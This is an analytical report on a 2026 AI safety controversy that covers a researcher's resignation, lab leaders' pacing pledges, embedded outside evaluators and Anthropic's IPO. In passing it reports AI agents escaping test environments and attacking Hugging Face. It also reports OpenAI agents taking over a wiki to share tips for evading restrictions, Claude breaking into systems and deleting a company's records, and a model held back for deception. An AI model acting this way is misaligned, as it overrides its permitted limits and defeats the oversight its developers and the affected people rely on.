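Coxon's own finances were more closely tied to the IPO. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before their shares vest. He therefore left with none, and said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His first shares would have vested in early November, a couple of weeks before trading began. He would probably have had to wait months longer to sell them, because employees usually agree not to sell shares for a period after an IPO. Axios did not report how many shares he had been due to receive, so it is unclear how much he gave up.

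Other accounts give a later joining date. TechSpot wrote that Coxon was at OpenAI from July 2023 to July 2026 and then moved to Anthropic. Citing the Daily Caller, paddo also gave July, and mentioned critics who put his time at Anthropic at six weeks. The Journal said only that he had left OpenAI "earlier this year". These dates conflict, since four months before September 8 is early May, and someone who joined in July could have served ten weeks at most. The four-month figure is better sourced, because Axios got it from Coxon himself, while TechSpot did not say where its dates came from. However, neither company had publicly confirmed his account.

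The difference hardly matters for the money, since he left before the six months were up on either account. It matters more for how well he knew Anthropic, which some coverage greatly overstated. Fortune ran an AP story, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), under a headline about what he had seen in three years at "the lab". Coxon had said that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and most of that time was at OpenAI.

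Coxon also kept his OpenAI shares, according to Axios. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, argued that giving up his Anthropic stock shielded Coxon from the charge that he stood to make millions from its IPO. It does, but OpenAI was preparing its own share sale, reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and he could still profit from that. Even so, his finances do not explain the posts. It is hard to say which way the OpenAI shares would have pushed him, since talk of all-powerful AI might raise the company's value but a ban on improving models would surely lower it. And if he had wanted to help OpenAI at Anthropic's expense, he would hardly have written that OpenAI's staff understood the stakes less well.

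### Objections to Coxon

Gary Marcus had already dismissed Anthropic's talk of a pause in June as rhetoric for the coming IPO. In September, with a $2 trillion listing weeks away, Axios reported that many people saw the reply by Evan Hubinger, one of the colleagues who backed Coxon, as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The reasoning behind this charge is that a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be powerful, and therefore valuable. Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt".

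The charge is weak in Coxon's case. He had left the company and held none of its shares, and he was calling its conduct irresponsible and suggesting a ban on improving its product. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic was involved in the posts. Marcus's suspicion is more plausible when applied to the company's own publications. The date alone also doesn't show that Coxon timed his resignation to hurt the IPO, since anyone leaving Anthropic between June and November would have left during the preparations for the sale.

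Forlini mainly complained that Coxon had alarmed the public without telling people what to do. She wrote that he produced no emails or screenshots and named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear he caused would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing secret about what they do.

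Krietzberg's point is correct, since Coxon himself said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Axios called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, but the word does not fit someone who discloses no wrongdoing. The complaint about remedies is only half right. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban, and in the Journal he named government intervention and a coordinated slowdown as the alternatives to the race, but he did not give the detail a legislator would need to draft a bill. He had also written his appeal for researchers at the labs, who were in a position to act on it. But since he had also given interviews to the Journal, Axios, WIRED and TIME, he could fairly expect the public to ask what it should do. Forlini herself saw one advantage in the vagueness, because other researchers might find it easier to speak up if they did not have to bring proof.

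Critics also pointed to his short time at Anthropic. A few months is little time to judge a company's culture, and a pretraining researcher would not necessarily see how its safety teams make decisions. This weakens his remark about paranoia, which rests only on his impressions. It matters less for his account of why Anthropic races, which the company's own statements support, and for his claim about what its staff believe, which longer-serving colleagues confirmed. He had also spent most of three years at OpenAI, long enough to form a view of the people there.

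Some sceptics focused on the publicity, pointing to the 18 minutes between the Journal's article and the first post, and to three AI policy accounts that had shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo considered this an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Sceptics also alleged that money from AI safety groups was behind the campaign. paddo found this claim less well supported, but nobody had answered it. The timing suggests that Coxon planned his announcement and that some people knew of it beforehand. That would matter if he had presented it as spontaneous or if someone had paid him to say things he did not believe. Otherwise, the planning has no bearing on whether his claims are true.

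Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether Coxon could have done more good by staying and raising his concerns inside Anthropic. Coxon thought that Anthropic already understood the danger and was racing because of its competitors, so persuading his managers of the risk would have changed little. Staying might be good advice for someone who thinks that a company is ignoring a danger. The objection also has some force for safety researchers, whose work might make the models less dangerous whatever the company's strategy, but much less for Coxon, whose job was to make them more capable.

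Earlier warnings give another reason for doubt. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). The engineer's mistake shows that people inside the labs can be confidently wrong about timing, which is a reason to give Coxon's dates less weight than his reports of what colleagues believe. But one wrong prediction does not refute a later one, particularly after three years of rapid progress.

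### Earlier resignations

Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's project on controlling superintelligence, gave a similar warning to Coxon's when he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Leike was more senior than Coxon and worked directly on the problem. His complaint was also more specific, because he described how his employer had set its priorities, whereas Coxon mostly described a trap that had caught the whole industry.

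Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He had joined in 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. In a footnoted letter that ended with a poem, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", not only from AI or biological weapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", PC Gamer reported. He left to study poetry. The letter, which received about a million views, was even less specific than Coxon's posts.

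Coxon's audience was more than 25 times Leike's and well over 100 times Sharma's, though he was junior to both and disclosed no more than they had. Coxon told WIRED that the difference was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. Forlini also thought that the Hugging Face breach had given people a concrete example of AI out of control. In paddo's view, the replies from Coxon's colleagues made the difference, because people still at the company had confirmed his claim. Those replies began within hours, so the view counts can't show how far the posts would have spread without them.

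Lichtenberg added that the public was already angry about AI for other reasons. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity bills. When Leike resigned, there was hardly any organised opposition to data centres. Lichtenberg also described what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma or Leike.

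Leike had joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Coxon had also moved there because he thought it was the safer company. But in September Coxon left the AI industry altogether. He told WIRED that he might become an independent commentator or, if the worst did not happen, work for an auditor or another outside body that checks what the labs do.

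## September 9 to 14: the labs and the politicians respond

Within hours of Coxon's posts, current Anthropic employees wrote on X that he was right. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took this to mean that the company was not on a path to a plan. Hubinger's wording was milder, since it left open that Anthropic might still succeed.

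Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two of Anthropic's safety researchers, also backed Coxon. Benton called his account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

paddo counted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the insiders who confirmed the warning, along with two OpenAI safety staff who wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. But Pachocki had made his main argument two days before Coxon resigned. In a blog post on September 6, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. On the same day, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". Because Pachocki wrote first, nobody can put his view down to the excitement over Coxon's posts, which makes it better evidence of what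 senior people at the labs believed.

The companies said little. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's statement is compatible with Hubinger's, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still not know how to control a superintelligence. It did not address Coxon's criticism, though, because he had called Anthropic's safety efforts earnest and objected to the race.

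### What a personal probability shows

Hubinger's 10% is a degree of confidence, not a measurement. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, and Hubinger did not publish a calculation behind his number, so readers learn little from it about how dangerous AI is.

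Hubinger's 10% estimate does show how worried he is, which was the point in dispute. Coxon had claimed that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and Hubinger, who is one of those people, agreed under his own name while still employed. But he did not endorse Coxon's date, "the end of the decade". His estimate covers the ten years to 2036, and if the risk were spread evenly over that period, the chance by the end of 2030 would be roughly 4%.

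Other well-known estimates are similar. Lichtenberg noted that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these researchers know the same arguments and read one another's work, and because people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment.

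Hubinger's remark about the missing plan deserves more weight than his estimate of the probability of extinction. He leads the relevant research, so he is in a good position to know whether a plan exists, and an investor can take the remark seriously without accepting any such estimate. The investor and researcher Azeem Azhar immediately connected the risk to the listing, writing that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk had "better appear on their S-1", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026).

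### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for the whole industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He had argued in an earlier essay that even slowing AI substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He now wrote that two developments had convinced him that companies must slow down.

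The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In June, Favaro and Clark had written for Anthropic that recursive self-improvement had not happened. Amodei now wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

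His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but he thought a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he arrived at this timeframe. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged Anthropic's own, less severe incidents.

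Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. He said the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He said current models show the faults researchers need to study, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

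His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. They would start with measures that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

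Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. They would also get desks, badges and company laptops, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

This addressed a gap in the pause that Anthropic proposed in June, which had depended on verification that did not yet exist. Evaluators who work inside a company can see training runs that outsiders cannot, and they might report incidents that the company would rather not mention. Nolan gave a recent example from OpenAI, whose agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips for evading restrictions. OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode until researchers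 found it.

The pledge did not include a slower schedule for Anthropic's own models. Amodei wrote that companies should take "adequate time" to align and safeguard a model and that outside evaluators should confirm this. But any limit on speed was part of the second step and depended on other companies. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The second step also faces a legal obstacle, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let the labs discuss safety, and said governments would not need to take part in the talks. Constantin pointed out that the European Union could not easily grant such a waiver. It abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and its later guidance for competitors who set standards together protects only sustainability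 agreements.

The same day, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing the frontier, that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea, and that OpenAI would do the same. He added that his staff had talked a great deal about pacing in the preceding weeks. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

### How far Amodei agreed with Coxon

On September 13 Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo, who reported the remark, concluded that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but proposed the opposite solution.

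Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted improvement to continue at a slower rate. But Coxon had raised the ban as only one possible way to prevent a global race. In the same post, he wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made "pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable", according to The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Amodei's second step is an agreement of this kind.

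They disagreed more deeply about who should decide. Coxon objected to private companies deciding on their own to start moving toward self-improving models. Under Amodei's plan, a company would first let evaluators in and then negotiate limits with its competitors, while the government's immediate task was to permit those talks. Amodei also called on governments to make the other frontier companies accept evaluators. Until governments did so, Anthropic would keep deciding how fast to build, which was the arrangement Coxon had resigned over.

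Amodei's proposal was much more specific than Coxon's about how to check that companies complied. Amodei named METR, one of the two organisations that had reviewed the Hugging Face breach, as a possible evaluator and described what its staff would examine. Coxon did not say who would detect a company that broke a ban. A ban would also need inspectors, so Coxon could have adopted this part of Amodei's plan without giving up any of his demands.

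### The case against the pledges

Several critics objected that companies were once again promising to supervise themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race. Anthropic was preparing its IPO and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but did not think he should have so much power over the outcome.

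In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) attacked the choice of evaluator. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also wrote that METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke its access at any time.

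That last objection is hard to answer. Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent, but a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions. A month later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions exclude the crudest conflicts of interest, but they do not deal with friendships or give evaluators the power to stop anything.

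New York Assembly member Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. He wrote this before Altman promised to let evaluators in voluntarily. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. OpenAI's Dean Ball admitted that the company did not yet have one. OpenAI did not address the lobbying in its reply. The lobbying is the best evidence for the critics' view that the labs prefer promises they can withdraw.

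A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and often uses them to keep newcomers out. Washington's handling of AI that summer gave the charge some support. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies met officials at the White House and left with a voluntary framework that the government did not publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. Private talks among the leading labs under an antitrust waiver could exclude smaller companies in the same way. Amodei had also written that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a suspicious reader could take as a promise to keep the leading labs ahead.

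But a limit on the most advanced models restricts the companies that build them and gives companies that are behind a chance to catch up. Evaluators cost money, but Amodei proposed them only for frontier companies, which can afford them. The risk of regulatory capture therefore comes mainly from letting rivals negotiate in private, and a government could reduce it by attending the talks and publishing the results. Amodei mentioned the accusation in his essay only to say that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation despite it. The company's record supports him, since in June he asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own releases.

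### Reactions in Washington

Politicians from both parties responded within about two days of Coxon's posts. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced he would soon introduce a bill "to ban superintelligence and pause AI development", though paddo noted that Sanders had already been drafting it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts who had recently introduced her own bill on advanced models, said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines", according to SiliconANGLE. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

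The Trump administration was less receptive. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". His objection applies to an American ban and, less directly, to any slowdown that leaves China out. Amodei's plan put the agreement among democracies before the one with China, though he wrote that the steps did not have to happen in strict order. He answered Bessent that the United States could join coordinated pacing without losing its lead.

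On September 14 President Trump dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. For Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, the remark made a compulsory slowdown look less likely, whatever Congress was saying. The remark did not rule out milder measures, which the administration accepted two weeks later.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the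 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gave outside evaluation the president's backing but did not slow the companies down.

### What came of the pledges by December

OpenAI provided the clearest case of a lab holding back a model, seven weeks before it signed agreements with any embedded assessors. On September 28 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Shelving the model while competitors were free to continue was more than Altman had promised on September 12. But OpenAI made the decision alone, based on its own tests, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,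 in November.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company kept the right to make them remove certain sensitive information from what they published.

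METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, says that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms.

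METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This gave some outside support to Amodei's claim in September that self-improvement had begun. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

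These reports partly answer Gyges. METR's social ties did not stop it from publishing a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and the promise that evaluators could publish without editorial control covered their conclusions better than their evidence.

OpenAI fell further short of its pledge. On November 16, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn runs, would place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes.) Goodfire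 would examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

The assessors had less access than an employee, and none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff could talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI had approved in advance. If other employees approached them, they had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". Apollo could publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it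 independently. OpenAI could ask for the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

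The missing standards may explain why the programme started cautiously, though Altman had not said it would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had presented the programme as a way to fulfil the White House accord and had not mentioned the September pledge.

The second and third steps of Amodei's plan advanced less. The White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He now looked to legislation to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law he outlined would also require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

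In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed people could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this optimism without arguing for it. Amodei did not say what evidence would change the company's mind, and two months earlier the head of its alignment research had said that the company did not yet have a plan.

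## September 14: Axios reports that the uproar will not slow the listing

On Monday, September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Axios published a short article titled *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026). Primack wrote that "multiple sources" considered Anthropic "still likely" to go public in 2026.

That is weaker than the headline. The sources said only that the sale was "likely" by the end of the year, while most forecasts since June had named October. A two-month delay because of the uproar would therefore have contradicted the headline but not the sources. Primack did not say how many sources he had, or whether they worked for Anthropic, its banks or its investors. People in any of those groups might know the plans, but they would also want the sale to look on course. The article included no statement from Anthropic.

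The rest was Primack's own analysis, except for the news, which he credited to Business Insider, that Anthropic had decided to list on Nasdaq. The decision suggests that preparations were continuing, but it is weak evidence about the date, because a company has to pick an exchange whenever it lists. Primack also did not say when Anthropic had decided, so the choice may have come before Coxon resigned. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Anthropic was still on schedule for an autumn debut on Nasdaq (*U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026). Trading began there on November 19, within the sources' deadline but later than October.

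### How investors took the warnings

Primack's main reason was that neither Anthropic's business nor investors' fear of missing out had changed in a week. He gave no figures for the business, though few large customers could have switched suppliers in six days. He linked to a September 10 Axios article, Peck's *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), to support his point about investors.

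Peck had asked analysts and investors whether the warnings from Anthropic's staff worried them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said no, and that the end of civilisation did not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on how much revenue these companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

Some thought the warnings were good for sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against dangerous models. Singh said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". The argument about defence works for cyberattacks, where one model can help to block another, but not for the danger that Coxon and Hubinger had described. Nobody was selling a defence against a superintelligence, and Hubinger had just said that Anthropic did not have a plan for controlling one.

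Others were less comfortable. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that talk of doom would prompt the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, which would shrink the other shareholders' portion of the company. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

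Anthropic had already had failures of the kind Malek feared. In one of the four incidents it assessed on September 9, Claude had deleted a real company's records. None of the people Peck quoted mentioned these failures.

Peck's article only partly supports Primack. It appeared two days before Amodei's essay, so it shows how investors reacted to a warning about extinction, but not how they reacted to a chief executive's call to slow his own industry down. That call matters more to a shareholder because a slowdown could reduce profits within a year.

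The calm is also weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. If AI killed everyone, no investment would pay out, so an investor gains nothing by selling AI shares to guard against that outcome. Share prices mostly reflect outcomes in which people survive, so investors could believe Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and still buy.

### Whether a slower pace would hurt the business

Primack acknowledged that Anthropic had promised outside evaluation and that pacing might delay its new models. But OpenAI had made similar pledges, so he did not expect Anthropic to lose ground to its main rival. That is reasonable for OpenAI, but Anthropic has other competitors. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the technology analyst Dan Ives's view that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Ives also noted that China was not slowing down,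 and the Chinese lab Z.AI had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that there was a slowdown. He told Roytburg that the labs had not announced a halt to training, and that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". If Luria was right, that would support Primack's conclusion about the listing, but only because the pledges were too weak to threaten Anthropic's revenue.

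Primack also thought that the models already on sale could still bring in an "insane amount" of revenue. The steep rise in Anthropic's revenue over the past year supports this, and many companies had presumably not yet bought what they would eventually use. In August, however, Anthropic had told investors that most customers want the best model available. If so, Anthropic would lose most of them once a competitor offered a better model, and the freely downloadable Kimi K3 had already come close. Revenue from existing models could sustain Anthropic through a delay of some months, but probably not through the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei had said would be valuable.

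He then mentioned what he called a cynical argument, that pacing might improve Anthropic's accounts by reducing its computing costs. Luria made a similar case to Roytburg about Microsoft, Amazon and Google. While AI improves quickly, those companies have to keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and keep earning from the ones they have, so their spending falls while their revenue keeps rising. Amazon did this with its warehouses after the pandemic.

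The argument is less convincing for Anthropic. The company rents much of its computing power and could end its contract with SpaceX at short notice. But it needs chips to run Claude for paying customers as well as to train new models, and Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training. A buyer who valued Anthropic at $2 trillion was also paying for years of rapid growth, and saving a few billion dollars on chips would not make up for losing much of it. Primack added that anyone who believed the charge of regulatory capture would have another reason to buy the shares.

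He also said that Anthropic would not be the first listed frontier lab. Investors could already buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and in SpaceX. This shows that the stock market will accept companies that build frontier models, but both companies have large businesses besides AI. Anthropic depends almost entirely on Claude, so a strict new law or a serious accident would hit its shares much harder. SpaceX was also a mixed precedent. Its shares jumped after its June IPO and then quickly tumbled, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

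### The need for capital and OpenAI's delay

Primack's last reason was that Anthropic still needed the money. He accepted that the company could delay the IPO and raise more from private investors, but wrote that no frontier lab could stay out of the capital markets altogether.

That explains why Anthropic had to raise money, but not why it had to sell shares to the public in 2026. OpenAI had similar costs and was choosing to wait. Private investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. In September, OpenAI was in talks to raise more at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, according to media reports cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. The public market can still provide more at once. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, while a separate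 private sale brought in $26 billion (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). That private sale would have been very large for almost any other company, so Anthropic could probably have delayed its IPO, though the delay would have been expensive.

Sam Altman told Fortune in a September 11 interview that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Asked whether he meant 2027, he said only "not 2026". Some outlets, including Xinhua, reported that he had confirmed a 2027 listing, though he had not said that.

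But OpenAI had been leaning towards 2027 before the alarms of July and September. The New York Times reported this in June, according to Ma, and a main consideration then was the performance of SpaceX's shares. The war with Iran also unsettled markets. The June report counts against the claim in Garfinkle's headline that markets were not to blame. Garfinkle also wondered whether executives found it easier to discuss apocalyptic fears than present concerns. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but the September alarms can at most have confirmed a delay his company was already considering. Primack also noted the earlier leaning, and he was right not to treat OpenAI's decision as a response to the uproar.

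Altman said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company". In *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) thought his comments put pressure on Amodei, who had called for a slowdown on the day the interview came out.

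The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. A lab that may soon have to hold back its best product could do so more easily before it has millions of new shareholders and a share price that falls within minutes of the announcement. But the difference is one of degree. OpenAI's private investors also expect a return on their $180 billion, and Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation after listing. Altman's case would have been stronger if he had named a decision that OpenAI could make as a private company but not as a listed one.

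### Whether a listing makes a company more open

Primack suggested Anthropic might argue that the uproar was a reason to go ahead with the listing, because a public company has to be more transparent and transparency improves safety. He did not report that anyone at Anthropic had made this argument.

Securities law requires a company's prospectus to include audited accounts and describe its most important contracts and any significant lawsuits. After listing, the company must keep filing financial reports and announce certain major events within days. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained a serious falsehood or left out required information. A company rarely faces that kind of penalty for a falsehood or omission in a safety report on its website.

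The disclosure rules are meant to protect investors, which limits what companies must reveal. Much depends on whether a fact is "material", which under the Supreme Court's test means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. A danger to the public counts only if it could also affect the value of the shares, for instance through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. A listed company also does not have to publish every material fact as soon as it learns of it. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over silence alone, but they can sue if the silence makes something the company said misleading.

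Anthropic's own cyber incidents fall into this gap. A 2023 SEC rule gave listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack after judging it material, but it concerned threats to the company's own systems and data. Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, so the rule would probably not have applied. Even if it had, a company valued at nearly $1 trillion could have argued that the damage was too small to be material. Anthropic published all four incidents while it was still private and no securities rule required it to.

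The rules also do not specifically require a lab to publish the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, its plans for training the next model or its staff's private estimates of the risk. The evaluators that Amodei had promised to let in were much more likely to see these. But their access, unlike the duty to file with the SEC, depended on Anthropic's consent.

A listing is more useful for showing who is in charge. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wrote that the prospectus showed who could pause the release of a model, and urged investors to find out whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The authority described in a filing would be tested only in a bad quarter.

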